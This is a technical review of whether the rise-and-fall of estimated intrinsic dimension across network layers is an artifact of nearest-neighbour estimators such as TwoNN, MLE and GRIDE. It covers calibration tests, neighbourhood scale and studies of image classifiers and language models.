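# Is the rise and fall of intrinsic dimension across network layers a measurement artifact?

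## What the rise-and-fall profile is and what would make it an artifact

A neural network passes its input through a sequence of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The intrinsic dimension (ID) of a layer is roughly the number of independent quantities that vary in its output as the network's input changes. Researchers have estimated ID for image classifiers, protein models and language models, and most found that the estimate rises over the early layers and falls over the later ones. This curve is called the rise-and-fall profile, or "hunchback".

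A common reading of the profile is that early layers spread the data out and later layers compress it to what the task needs. That reading depends on the measurement, because researchers can't observe intrinsic dimension directly. They have to estimate it from a few hundred or a few thousand points in a space with thousands of coordinates, where the usual methods have known weaknesses. Some or all of the profile may therefore come from the estimation rather than the networks.

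### Layers, point clouds and a sheet of paper

When a photograph passes through an image classifier, each unit in a layer produces one number, its activation. The list of activations that an input produces at a layer is that input's representation at the layer. A list of n numbers specifies a point in n-dimensional space, so 500 photographs give a point cloud of 500 points. The ambient dimension of the cloud is n, the width of the layer. In VGG-16, a widely used classifier, the ambient dimension is 150,528 at the input (the color values of the pixels), 802,816 at the first pooling layer, and 4,096 at the last hidden layers.

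The points do not spread through all of that space. *Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks* (Recanatesi, Advani and colleagues, 2019) explains this with a sheet of paper curled into a roll. Every speck of ink on the sheet has three spatial coordinates, but two numbers, its distances along and across the sheet, are enough to locate it. The ambient dimension is three and the intrinsic dimension is two. Crumpling the sheet or moving it into a space of a hundred dimensions would not change its intrinsic dimension.

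A sheet of paper correctly counts as two-dimensional from further away and three-dimensional at distances smaller than its thickness, where the molecules extend in three directions. Similarly, the estimated dimension of data depends on the neighbourhood scale, the distance over which the method compares points.

### The 2019 measurement

The founding result comes from Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*. They took 14 image classifiers (AlexNet, eight VGG networks and five ResNets) pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in about 1,000 categories. They drew 500 photographs from each of the seven largest categories (koalas, butterflies and five breeds of dog), passed them through each network and stored the representations at a selection of layers. They then estimated the dimension of each category's representations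 separately, on repeated random subsets of 450 points, and averaged the results.

They used TwoNN, which estimates intrinsic dimension using only the distances from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. These two distances tend to be almost equal when the intrinsic dimension is high, so ratios close to one give a high estimate.

To compare shallow and deep networks, Ansuini and colleagues plotted the estimates against relative depth, a layer's position divided by the total number of layers. In the VGG and ResNet families, the estimate peaked at about 100 to 120, at a relative depth of 0.2 to 0.4, then fell steadily, often to around ten at the output. They expected a value of that order because ten binary digits are enough to label 1,000 categories. The argument doesn't fit exactly, since each estimate used photographs of a single category.

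They also measured the last hidden layer on larger samples of about 2,000 photographs from all the categories together. The estimate ranged from about 12 for ResNet-152 to about 25 for AlexNet, and networks with lower values made fewer errors on new images (correlation 0.94). The correlation disappeared, though, when they retrained one VGG-16 from 50 random starting points. They attributed this to how little the 50 copies varied in accuracy.

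The rise was weaker in AlexNet than in the other networks, and absent in a small network for handwritten digits. Ansuini and colleagues noted that TwoNN is roughly accurate up to a dimension of about 20 and tends to underestimate beyond it, so they treated higher values, which include the whole upper part of the hump, as lower bounds. They could still exclude the simplest explanation, that the estimate just tracks layer width, because in VGG-16 it kept rising after the width had begun to shrink.

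Recanatesi and colleagues reported expansion followed by compression in the same year, in two smaller image classifiers and with two different estimators. Studies of transformers, the architecture behind current language models, later found similar curves, though their shapes vary. *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues, 2023) reports that the estimate peaks early in protein and image transformers, at about 20 to 32, and in most of them climbs again near the end. *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports a much later peak in language models, in the middle-to-deep layers.

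### Three meanings of "artifact"

Someone who calls the profile an artifact could mean any of three things:

- **Estimator error.** The method returns a wrong value for the quantity it targets.
- **Misnaming.** The curve is a real and repeatable property of the point clouds, but it is not the dimension of a manifold (a smooth surface, possibly curved, of any number of dimensions).
- **Dependence on choices.** The curve appears only for certain data, certain neighbourhood scales or certain ways of normalizing the activations.

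Estimator error requires a better estimator, misnaming requires a new name, and dependence on choices requires a narrower claim. Evidence that settles one of these issues may not settle the other two.

### Estimator error

The natural test is to run the estimator on artificial data of known dimension, and TwoNN can fail it badly. In *IdEst*, Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot (2026) placed up to 200 points at even intervals along a helix, a one-dimensional curve, and the TwoNN estimate grew without limit as they added points. With even spacing, each point has a neighbour on either side at the same distance, so the ratio of the two distances is one, for which TwoNN gives an infinite dimension. MLE, a related estimator that uses more neighbours, also gave the wrong dimension, but a method based on the length of the shortest network of links joining all the points gave the correct one.

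Noise is a more common source of error than evenly spaced points. *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) describes a calibration of TwoNN on spheres of dimension one to eight, each sampled with 500 points in a 32-dimensional space with slight noise in every direction. TwoNN overestimated the dimension by factors of roughly 2 to 18, giving 18.7 for a circle. If the circle had radius one, its points were about 0.013 apart, much less than the noise of 0.05, so the distances between nearest neighbours mostly reflected the noise. The study marked all its dimension estimates as unreliable and drew no conclusions from them.

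Estimates can also be too low. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, show that TwoNN and MLE underestimate intrinsic dimension, and that the error grows drastically with the true dimension.

None of this is yet evidence against the shape of the profile. An estimator that underestimates dimension, especially when dimension is high, but still ranks the layers correctly would flatten a real hump and could not create a false one. To create a false hump, the error has to change with depth, for example because the noise or the spacing of the points differs from layer to layer. Strong support for the claim that the profile is an artifact would be a series of artificial point clouds, built to resemble successive layers but with constant dimension, for which the estimates still rise and fall. Evidence against the claim would be accurate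 estimates on artificial clouds that match the sample size, width and noise of real layers, or agreement on the shape among estimators that fail in different ways.

*Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (Huang, Chen and Chung, 2026) reports new measurements of AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 on the image sets that Ansuini and colleagues had released. The estimates from TwoNN, MLE and a newer method that also uses the angles between neighbours all rose and fell across the layers, but all three methods rely on nearest neighbours, so they could share a flaw. The newer method also has two versions, which differ only in how they compare those angles with simulated data. At the layer where one version peaks, at 115 to 248, the other gives 17 to 37. The two converge toward the output, so the choice of version affects the peak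 most rather than rescaling the whole profile uniformly.

### A real curve with the wrong name

Schulte and Rügamer accept the published curves but dispute what they measure. Nearly every standard layer is a Lipschitz map, meaning that it stretches distances by no more than some fixed factor, and a Lipschitz map cannot raise the dimension of the set it acts on. If so, the true dimension can only stay level or fall with depth, and a rising estimate must reflect something else. They suggest that it reflects how evenly the variance of the point cloud is spread over the directions of the space. Matrix entropy, a measure of that spread, rises and falls along with the estimated dimension in the models they tested.

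The sheet of paper shows how an estimate can rise while the dimension stays the same. The sheet is three-dimensional, but a method that compares specks of ink a centimetre apart will give an estimate of two. If the sheet is stretched to ten thousand times its thickness, the same method will give three. The stretch adds no dimension, because stretching by a fixed factor is a Lipschitz map, and such maps cannot raise dimension.

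Ansuini and colleagues added a random amount of brightness to each of the handwritten digit images on which their small network had shown no rise. This gave the images one more way to vary, so it cannot have lowered their true dimension. But the estimate for the input fell from about 13 to about 3, because the cloud of data points was now so long in one direction that it looked thin in the others. A network trained on the altered images showed a rise and a fall. Ansuini and colleagues took this as a sign that early layers strip away irrelevant features such as brightness. That may well be right, but the rise would then reflect a change in the cloud's proportions, not an increase in its true dimension.

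*Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (Hadfield, 2026) derives what TwoNN should return for a Gaussian point cloud whose variance differs by direction. The answer is approximately a quantity related to the participation ratio, which counts the directions with substantial variance. The cloud's true dimension is the number of directions with any variance, however small. The approximation can be inaccurate. For 1,000 points in a plane, TwoNN gave 1.94, close to the true value of 2, while Hadfield's quantity was 1.51.

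Part of the disagreement is about what "intrinsic dimension" means. Schulte and Rügamer's theorem concerns dimension in the limit of vanishing distances, which no finite sample reaches. Ansuini and colleagues defined intrinsic dimension as the minimal number of coordinates that describe the points "without significant information loss", and said that for real data it always depends on the scale. Under that definition, a layer can raise the dimension by making a negligible direction significant. Someone who accepts this looser definition can still call the measured quantity intrinsic dimension, but has to give up the claim that the network has created new degrees of freedom.

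The charge that the curve is misnamed gains support when the estimate rises where the true dimension provably cannot, and when a measure of variance reproduces the curve across many networks. Cases where the variance measure and the dimension estimate follow different courses would count against the specific proposal that the curve is spread of variance. Ansuini and colleagues found such a case in VGG-16 in 2019. The number of principal components needed for 90% of the variance followed much the same course in a trained network and in one with random weights, but the TwoNN curve was humped in the trained network and nearly flat in the random one.

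### Dependence on choices

Even when the estimates are accurate and correctly labelled, the shape of the profile can come from choices that have little to do with the network: which inputs to use, how many, at what scale to measure, and whether to rescale the activations first. Rescaling matters because it changes which points are neighbours.

*Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) shows how much the data can affect estimated dimension. Osman and colleagues compared texts cut off at a noun with texts cut off at a preposition, using the representation of the final word in each. In ordinary text, nouns had the higher estimated dimension at nearly every layer of Qwen3-8B. But the noun sample contained more than 2,600 different words, while the preposition sample contained about 43. When they matched the samples at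 25 words with 400 examples each, prepositions had the higher estimated dimension.

That result concerns the order of two curves, not the shape of either. A second experiment in the same study is more relevant to the shape. It used 10,000 samples throughout and varied the number of different nouns from 1 to 10,000. Most of the curves stayed low at all layers or high at all layers. At each scale, though, one intermediate number of nouns gave a curve that started among the low ones and reached the high ones by the final layers. A researcher who happened to pick that scale and number of nouns would report a rise with depth that disappears with a different number of nouns.

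Sensitivity to measurement choices does not by itself make the profile an artifact, as the example of the paper with two correct answers shows. The values may shift with the scale while the hump remains. If the hump disappeared in the same network under another choice that a careful researcher could equally have made, that would suggest an artifact. A hump that survived a wide range of such choices would be evidence against one. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (Doimo, 2025) gives an example for ResNet-152, using 90,000 photographs where the 2019 study had used 500 per category. The estimates fell as the neighbourhoods grew, most of all where they were highest, but the curve still rose and fell. This is good evidence on sample size for one image classifier, but it says little about normalization or about language models, where the choice of words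 and tokens adds decisions that photographs do not require.

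## How nearest-neighbour estimators work and where they go wrong

Most published rise-and-fall profiles come from TwoNN, MLE or GRIDE, which all infer dimension from how quickly volume grows with radius. Halving the radius of a ball leaves half the length in one dimension, a quarter of the area in two and an eighth of the volume in three. In d dimensions, multiplying the radius by u multiplies the volume by uᵈ. We can't directly measure the volume a point cloud occupies, but the number of points inside a ball is a good substitute where the points are evenly spread.

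### Deriving TwoNN

Facco, d’Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, introduced TwoNN. For a given data point, let r₁ be the distance to its nearest neighbour, r₂ the distance to its second-nearest, and μ the ratio r₂/r₁. The derivation then goes as follows:

1. Assume that the points fall independently of each other and that their density is constant out to distance r₂. The density can have any value, and it can be different elsewhere in the cloud.
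2. Consider the ball of radius r₂ around the data point. Exactly one other point, the nearest neighbour, lies inside it. Because the density is constant, that neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball.
3. The probability that the neighbour lies within a fraction u of the radius is therefore uᵈ. The ratio μ exceeds a number t when r₁ is less than r₂/t, so P(μ > t) = t⁻ᵈ for any t of at least 1. This is a Pareto distribution.
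4. The natural logarithm of μ then follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/d.

The average of log μ over all n data points estimates 1/d, so its inverse estimates the dimension:

d̂ = n / (log μ₁ + log μ₂ + … + log μₙ)

*The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2022) uses n − 1 in place of n, which removes a slight bias. The formula treats the n ratios as independent, although two data points can share a neighbour. This seems harmless, because removing the shared neighbours barely changes the estimate, according to *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021).

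Facco and colleagues estimated d slightly differently. Taking logarithms in step 3 gives −log P(μ > t) = d log t, a straight line through the origin with slope d, so they fitted such a line to the observed ratios. They also discarded the largest 10% of the ratios, which can change the estimate greatly. In one test, they generated 2,500 points in 20 dimensions, with distances from the centre that followed a heavy-tailed (Cauchy) distribution. The estimate was 6.05 with all the ratios and 22.16 without the largest 10%.

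### MLE and GRIDE

Step 2 works for larger neighbourhoods too. If T_k is the distance to the k-th neighbour, the k − 1 nearer neighbours lie at random inside the ball of radius T_k, and each of them supplies a log ratio with mean 1/d. MLE averages these log ratios and inverts the result:

d̂(x) = [ (1/(k−1)) · Σ log(T_k / T_i) ]⁻¹, summed over i = 1, …, k−1

This gives a separate estimate for every data point x. Levina and Bickel, who devised the method, averaged these estimates directly. According to Doimo, David MacKay later showed that the correct procedure is to average their inverses and then invert the result. With that rule and k = 2, MLE is the same as TwoNN.

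GRIDE compares the distance to neighbour number 2k with the distance to neighbour number k. The outer ball has 2k − 1 points inside it, and the k-th is the middle one, so the inner ball typically has half the volume of the outer one. If the ratio of the two distances is μ, then μᵈ is about 2, and d is about log 2 / log μ. This relation is exact for the median ratio, whatever the value of k. Hadfield gives the same shortcut for TwoNN. The full probability density of the ratio is

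p(μ) = d · (μᵈ − 1)^(k−1) / [ B(k,k) · μ^((2k−1)d + 1) ]

where B(k,k), the beta function, is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The GRIDE estimate is the value of d that makes the observed ratios most likely. No formula gives this value directly, but a computer can find it in a fraction of a second. Setting k = 1 recovers the Pareto distribution of TwoNN.

A larger k steadies the estimate by making the ratios vary less from point to point, but the density has to be constant over a larger region. The smallest neighbourhoods seem to be best on clean artificial data. *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) tried several pairs of neighbours in a related estimator, and the first and second neighbours consistently gave the most accurate results.

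### High estimates rest on small differences

On a straight line, the second neighbour is typically 2.7 times as far away as the first, and on a plane 1.65 times. (These are geometric means, the kind of average that corresponds to averaging logarithms.) The gap closes quickly as the dimension grows:

| Second neighbour farther than the first by | Mean log ratio | Estimated dimension |
| --- | --- | --- |
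| 10% | 0.0953 | 10.5 |
| 5% | 0.0488 | 20.5 |
| 1% | 0.00995 | 100.5 |

Ansuini and colleagues' estimates of intrinsic dimension peaked at 100 to 120 in VGG and ResNet classifiers, which means the second neighbour was only 0.8% to 1% farther away than the first. At the output, the estimate was often around ten, which means the second neighbour was about 10% farther away.

Systematic distortions are a more serious concern than random scatter, because the same distortion affects low and high estimates very differently. Adding 0.001 to the mean log ratio changes an estimate of 10 to 9.9, but an estimate of 100 to 91. The relative sampling error of TwoNN depends only on the number of points. For 450 points, it is about 9% either way at any dimension (a 95% interval), or about ten at an estimate of 110, which is far too little to produce a hump ten times as high as its tail.

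### Stretching the cloud and thickening it

Multiplying every distance by a constant c does not change the TwoNN estimate, because (c·r₂)/(c·r₁) = r₂/r₁. The same is true of MLE and GRIDE. A layer that uniformly enlarges the whole point cloud therefore does not change any of these estimates.

This matters for language models, where the representation vectors tend to get longer from layer to layer. Schulte and Rügamer measured this in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, using 10,000 passages of Wikipedia text. The distances between neighbours grew along with the lengths. In the early layers, the distances to the first and second neighbours grew by about the same amount as the distances to the 32nd and 64th. Adding the same amount to two unequal distances brings their ratio closer to one, which raises the estimate. For example, distances of 10 and 11 give an estimate of 10.5, while distances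 of 20 and 21 give 20.5. In the later layers, the distances to farther neighbours grew slightly faster, and the estimates fell slightly.

Schulte and Rügamer think the growing length of the representations is very likely what drives the neighbours apart. Uniform growth has no effect on the estimated dimension, so the cloud must also change shape for the estimate to rise. They recognize this and ask whether the expansion favours certain directions.

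Thickening a point cloud slightly in many directions at once adds a nearly equal amount to every distance. Noise has this effect. If it moves each point independently, with standard deviation σ in each of D directions, every squared distance grows by about 2Dσ², and when D is large the increase is almost the same for every pair of points. Trained networks don't normally add random noise when researchers record their activations, but small variations in the inputs, such as slight differences in lighting or texture, can have the same effect.

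### Calibration without noise

TwoNN does very well on easy cases. With 2,500 points, Facco and colleagues estimated a dimension of 14.09 for a 14-dimensional cube and 2.01 for a "Swiss roll", a plane rolled up in three dimensions. These estimates use all the ratios, but discarding the largest tenth barely changed them. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) rates TwoNN a top performer among estimators that treat the data as locally flat.

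The cube in that test had no edges, because Facco and colleagues had joined its opposite faces so that a point leaving on one side would come back on the other. Real point clouds have edges, and these matter more as the dimension grows. Schulte and Rügamer's finding that the underestimate grows with the true dimension comes from samples of 5,000 points spread uniformly through balls, with 20 samples for each dimension. Changing the number of neighbours in MLE did not fix the problem. For cubes with ordinary edges and 32,000 points, Doimo reports an estimate of 1.97 when the true dimension was two. When it was 50, GRIDE gave 34 using the first two neighbours and 30 using the 16th and 32nd.

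In a 50-dimensional ball, the outermost tenth of the radius contains 99.5% of the volume, so nearly every point is close to the edge. There are no points beyond the edge, so the second neighbour is farther away than it would be in an unbounded cloud. This makes the ratio of the second neighbour's distance to the first's too large, and the dimension estimate too low. Neighbours are also far apart. Of 5,000 random points in the ball, the one nearest the centre is typically at 84% of the radius, compared with 1.4% in two dimensions. Getting a point within 10% of the radius in 50 dimensions would take about 10⁵⁰ points.

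*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) also attributes a downward bias to edges and treats its TwoNN values as lower bounds. Facco and colleagues say that sharp edges cause overestimation, which is hard to reconcile with any of these results.

The width of the layer has little effect on the estimate. Schulte and Rügamer held the true dimension at 50 and placed the points in spaces with more and more dimensions, and the estimates hardly changed. Ansuini and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy in a space of 100,000 dimensions. This is expected, because placing points in a higher-dimensional space doesn't change the distances between them.

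Some methods try to correct the downward bias by comparing the data with simulated points. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025) describes MiND_KL, which draws random samples from balls of each dimension and picks the dimension whose neighbour distances best match those in the data. DANCo does something similar with both distances and angles. The correction is less accurate the less the data resemble a uniform ball. On the heavy-tailed data in 20 dimensions, DANCo gave about 13, while TwoNN (without the largest ratios) gave about 22. *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* proposes L2N2, which has much less bias than its competitors on standard benchmarks, but small samples still affect it significantly in high dimensions.

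### Calibration with noise and with regular spacing

Noise, by contrast, raises the estimate. Denti and colleagues generated 5,000 points along a spiral in three dimensions and added noise to each coordinate. The spiral is one-dimensional, but TwoNN gave 2.99, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.91 to 3.08. The interval accounts only for random scatter in the estimate, not for the error from measuring the noise instead of the spiral. GRIDE gave 0.997 when it used the 750th and 1,500th neighbours.

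The error can be much larger when the noise has more dimensions to fill, as it was for the noisy spheres in *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate*. The study lists three causes: too few points, curvature at the scale of the neighbours, and an ambient dimension that was high relative to that of the sphere. A high ambient dimension does harm when noise fills it, and the tests in which a larger space did no harm had no noise. A noise of 0.05 is small next to a circle of radius one, but if it applies to each of the 32 coordinates, it adds up to a typical distance of 0.4 between two points, about 30 times the spacing of the 500 points along the circle.

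The estimate of 18.7 for the circle probably combines two errors. Noise makes the circle a 32-dimensional cloud at the scale of the nearest neighbours, which raises the estimate, but TwoNN underestimates the dimension of such a cloud when it has few points. The spheres had dimensions from one to eight. If the smallest error, a factor of about 2, was for the eight-dimensional sphere, TwoNN estimated that sphere's dimension at about 16, lower than the circle's, so its estimates can't be trusted even to rank these point clouds by dimension.

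The evenly spaced helix of Mordacq and colleagues, for which the TwoNN estimate grew without limit, violates the other assumption in step 1, that points fall independently. Mordacq and colleagues consider this relevant to networks because some training methods adjust the representations of different inputs relative to one another. This matters less for measurements on new data. If a researcher draws new inputs at random and passes them one by one through a finished network, their representations are independent at every layer. Representations of training inputs are less certain to be independent, because training may have pushed them apart.

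### Whether such errors could create a peak

An underestimate that depends on the true dimension in the same way at every layer can flatten a peak but can't create one. Adding 0.01 to the mean log ratio comes close to Doimo's results for cubes, turning a true dimension of 2 into an estimate of 1.96 and 50 into 33. With the same addition, a network whose true dimension rose from 10 to 100 and fell back to 10 would give estimates of 9, 50 and 9, while a network that stayed at 50 would give 33 at every layer. This is only a rough illustration, because the rule can't produce an estimate above 100 and some published peaks are higher. If underestimation were the only problem, the real peaks would be taller than the published ones.

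Schulte and Rügamer agree that lower bounds would still allow comparisons between layers if the bias were consistent, but they conclude from their theorem that it isn't. The calibrations give a separate reason to doubt that the bias is consistent, because the error depends on the density of the points, the curvature of the cloud and its thickness relative to the spacing of the points, and all of these can change from layer to layer while the dimension stays the same.

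The density of points changes across layers. In ResNet-152, Doimo found a single broad concentration of points at layer 34, where the estimated dimension peaks. By layer 97 the points had separated into animals and objects, and around layer 140 into individual categories. These changes may not affect TwoNN much, because it only requires the density to be constant out to each point's second neighbour. If the density varies within that distance, the estimate can be far too low. In the heavy-tailed test it was less than a third of the true dimension, though discarding the largest ratios mostly corrected it.

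The effect of curvature is harder to judge. The estimator does well on the Swiss roll, but that test uses 2,500 points on a two-dimensional surface, so neighbours are much closer together than the turns of the roll. Near the peak of a real profile, a point's neighbours may be almost as far away as the point cloud is wide, and the cloud could bend considerably over such distances.

The low estimates at the end of the network seem more reliable. Ansuini and colleagues took the last hidden layer of VGG-16, where TwoNN estimated a dimension of about 18, and generated artificial Gaussian points with the same covariance. The estimate for the artificial points was far higher and grew with the sample size, while the estimate for the real data stayed stable. A general tendency of TwoNN to underestimate therefore can't explain the low value, though the test doesn't show whether the peak is an artifact.

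If the true dimension were the same at every layer, the error would have to vary about tenfold across layers to produce the profile of a typical VGG or ResNet. Edges reduced the estimate for the 50-dimensional cube by a factor of about 1.5, and heavy tails reduced the estimate for heavy-tailed data by a factor of 3.3 at worst. Noise raised the estimate for the circle by a factor of more than 18, so it is the only error with a measured size large enough to produce the profile alone. For noise to do this, the cloud of data points would have to be thin in some directions at the input, thicker in those directions in the early layers, and thin again near the output. Thin directions inflate the estimate only when the distance between neighbouring points is small compared with the thickness. If they cause the peak, remeasuring the same layers with fewer points or more distant neighbours should lower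 the peak much more than the rest of the curve.

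## Sample size and neighbourhood scale

For a nearest-neighbour estimator, using fewer points has the same effect as using more distant neighbours. A ball centred on a point and reaching its k-th nearest neighbour holds about k of the cloud's N points, so its size depends on the fraction k/N. Discarding half the points doubles that fraction, and so does doubling k. If two researchers run TwoNN on the same layer, one with 500 photographs and the other with 90,000, they are measuring it at different scales and can get different answers even if neither has made a mistake.

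Doimo therefore uses N/k as a single measure of scale, where k is the average rank of the neighbours and a high value means small neighbourhoods. In one test on images of the handwritten digit one, four nearest-neighbour estimators gave similar dimensions at a matched value of N/k, although one used 1,685 images and another 6,742. (Linear measures have a sample-size problem of their own, because N points cannot vary in more than N − 1 directions.)

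### Noise, curvature and the plateau between them

Researchers commonly vary the scale deliberately in two ways. Decimation re-estimates the dimension on smaller and smaller random subsets, while GRIDE keeps all the points and uses increasingly distant neighbours. With either method, researchers look for a plateau, a range of scales over which the estimate hardly changes, and take the value there as the dimension.

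A noisy spiral shows how the estimated dimension depends on neighbourhood scale. Doimo placed 20,000 points along a flat spiral and shifted each coordinate by a small random amount with standard deviation σ. When neighbours were closer together than σ, the TwoNN estimate was two, because the noise fills the plane at that scale. When they were more than about 10σ apart, the estimate was one. At much larger distances, a point's neighbours would include points on the next turn of the spiral, and this curvature would distort the estimate again. In high-dimensional clouds, edges also lower the estimate as neighbourhoods grow. The useful plateau therefore lies at distances larger than the noise but smaller than those at which curvature and edges distort the estimate.

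Decimation is less efficient than GRIDE at recovering the spiral's dimension of one. TwoNN on the decimated spiral still favoured a dimension of two when neighbours were 4σ apart on average, because some points had a second neighbour closer than σ. GRIDE favoured a dimension of one once the average distance reached about 3σ, because distances to higher-ranked neighbours vary less from point to point.

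A plateau does not prove that an estimate is right. The spiral has plateaus at both one and two, each correct for its own scale. Some real data have no clear plateau. For images of handwritten 1s, the estimate climbed from 8 to 13 as the neighbourhoods shrank, while for recordings of spoken letters GRIDE stayed near 17 over a fourfold range of N/k. A narrow error bar does not prove that an estimate is right either. For points spread evenly over two dimensions, GRIDE with k = 256 gave 1.930 ± 0.001, which excludes the true value of 2.

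A reviewer of Ansuini and colleagues' 2019 paper argued that objects can presumably vary in infinitely many ways, so the "real" dimension of real images is infinite, and researchers measure an effective dimension that depends on the noise and the sample size. Ansuini and colleagues accept that the dimension depends on scale, but consider an estimate reliable if it is at least approximately the same at different scales.

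### High dimensions leave little room to change the scale

In d dimensions, a ball that holds twice as many points has a radius only 2^(1/d) times as large. Decimation therefore changes the scale less and less as the dimension grows:

| Dimension | Increase in neighbour distance when 1 point in 16 remains | Cut in sample size needed to double the distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 300% | 4-fold |
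| 10 | 32% | 1,024-fold |
| 20 | 15% | about a million-fold |
| 100 | 3% | about 10³⁰-fold |

If the dimension at the peak is 100 to 120, as TwoNN estimates suggest for VGG and ResNet classifiers, no feasible amount of decimation will much increase the distance between neighbours. An estimate that stays stable under decimation at the peak is therefore only weak evidence about the dimension at other scales.

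Decimation can still reveal a peak caused by thickness. Suppose a cloud is d₀-dimensional apart from a slight thickness that adds about c to every squared distance. If the squared distance between neighbours would be s² without the thickness, the estimate is roughly d₀(1 + c/s²). When d₀ is 10 and c is nine times s², the estimate is 100. Keeping one point in 16 multiplies s² by 1.74 in ten dimensions, which lowers the estimate to about 62. Keeping one in 256 lowers it to about 40.

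Edges also make the estimate fall as neighbourhoods grow, but apparently by much less than thickening does. For Doimo's 50-dimensional cube, the estimate fell by only about an eighth when GRIDE moved to neighbours 16 times higher in rank. A small drop at the peak would therefore fit a cloud that really extends in many directions, while a drop of a third or more would suggest a thickened cloud of lower dimension.

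Doimo measured eight representations in ResNet-152, from the raw pixels to the output. He swept GRIDE from the first and second neighbours to the 256th and 512th, and for TwoNN he subsampled the 90,000 photographs down to about 350. The two methods gave similar values, though TwoNN was less stable at the peak. The highest estimates fell most as the neighbourhoods grew, which both explanations predict, and he did not try to distinguish between them. The hump in his layer-by-layer profile comes from the second and fourth neighbours, near the small end of the range, so it is mainly evidence about small neighbourhoods.

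The sample also affected the layers unevenly. It contained 300 photographs from each of 300 categories. At the peak, where the categories are still mixed, a photograph's neighbours can come from any of the 90,000 photographs. Near the output, where the categories have separated, most of its neighbours come from the 300 in its own category. The effective sample is therefore much larger at the peak, so the dimension is measured at a finer scale there and, if thickness matters, the estimate is higher. This may have exaggerated the hump, but it can't explain the hump in the 2019 study, which measured each category separately.

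### Decimation in VGG-16-R and the objection about hubs

Ansuini and colleagues estimated intrinsic dimension in VGG-16-R, a version of VGG-16 with its last layers retrained to recognize 40 computer-generated objects, using 1,440 images (36 views of each object). The estimated dimension rose at the first pooling layer and then fell steadily, to about 19 at the fourth pooling layer and lower after that. They ran their own decimation test on this network, in which they shuffled the images, split them into equal parts and averaged the dimension estimates from each part. They repeated this with different numbers of parts, up to 20, which left about 72 images in each. The estimates were stable over a wide range of sample sizes.

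They plotted the last four layers, from the fifth pooling layer to the output, so the test supports the low end of the profile but does not cover the peak.

The low end is fairly well supported. With all 1,440 images, an image's nearest neighbours can be other views of the same object. A part with 72 images has fewer than two views per object on average, so many of the neighbours must show different objects. The estimate barely changed despite this difference in neighbours. The result also agrees with the paper's comparison between real and artificial Gaussian points in the standard VGG-16.

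The reviewer who raised the question of infinite dimension also asked how well defined neighbours are in such large spaces. High-dimensional data often contain hubs, points that are among the nearest neighbours of very many others. The reviewer asked Ansuini and colleagues to look for hubs directly. The reviewer also pointed out that most earlier checks of TwoNN had used spaces of fewer than 100 dimensions.

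In the published paper, Ansuini and colleagues answered that decimation would eliminate hubs, so hubs can't severely affect an estimate that depends only weakly on sample size. This is only partly convincing. Keeping one image in 20 does remove any particular hub 95% of the time. But hubs tend to be the points closest to the centre of a cloud, and every random subset has its own central points, which can become new hubs. Hubs are also most likely where the dimension is high, but the plotted layers were the ones where it was low.

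Even so, hubs are unlikely to cause a false peak. A hub is unusually close to many other points, which would tend to make their first neighbour too near relative to their second. That increases the ratio of the second distance to the first and lowers the estimate.

### Two scales in smaller image classifiers

Recanatesi and colleagues used two estimators designed for different scales, rather than one estimator applied at many scales. They studied a small classifier for clothing images (Fashion-MNIST) and a residual network for small color photographs (CIFAR-10). They measured each category separately and averaged the results.

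The local estimator was the nearest-neighbour method of Facco and colleagues. The global one works as follows:

1. Link every point to its 20 nearest neighbours.
2. Measure the distance between any two points along the shortest chain of links. This is the geodesic distance, which follows the cloud around its bends instead of cutting across them.
3. Take the distribution of these distances around its most common value, from one standard deviation below to half of one above.
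4. Compare it with the same part of the distribution for points on spheres of various dimensions, and choose the dimension that fits best.

The comparison works because distances between random points on a sphere become more alike as its dimension grows.

With both estimators, intrinsic dimension rose and then fell across the layers of both trained networks. In the CIFAR-10 network, the local and global estimates differed substantially before training but were nearly equal afterwards. Recanatesi and colleagues suggest that training makes useful local information available globally. They also report that other estimators, when they converged reliably, agreed with these two.

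The agreement between the local and global estimates is evidence against thickness as the cause of the hump in these networks. Thickness lengthens every link by a similar amount, so it should lengthen the chains roughly in proportion and barely change the shape of their distribution. The local estimate would rise and the global one would hardly move. This argument fails if the thickness is large enough to change which points are linked. It also covers only fairly low dimensions, which Recanatesi and colleagues estimate to be on the order of ten. The peaks above 100 in larger classifiers have not been tested in a comparable way.

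### Scale sweeps in language models

Schulte and Rügamer used GRIDE to estimate intrinsic dimension in their three language models at six scales. They compared the distance to the second neighbour with the distance to the first, the fourth with the second, and so on up to the 64th with the 32nd. The average of the six estimates rose through the early layers of all three models. The rise probably extends beyond the smallest scale, because near and far neighbours moved away by similar amounts in those layers.

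In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) estimated intrinsic dimension in five 32-layer models on three collections of text. Each estimate used the final token's representation from each of 10,000 passages of 20 words. Before comparing layers, they plotted the estimate against the neighbourhood scale k for each combination of model and collection, and chose by eye a value of k where the estimate levelled off. All 15 chosen values were between 16 and 128, and 12 of them were 32 or 64.

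At these scales, all five models had a clear peak. In four of them it began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20, while in OPT-6.7B it lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. When Cheng and colleagues halved or doubled k, the curves kept their shape in every model, the peaks stayed in the same place, and the values changed very little.

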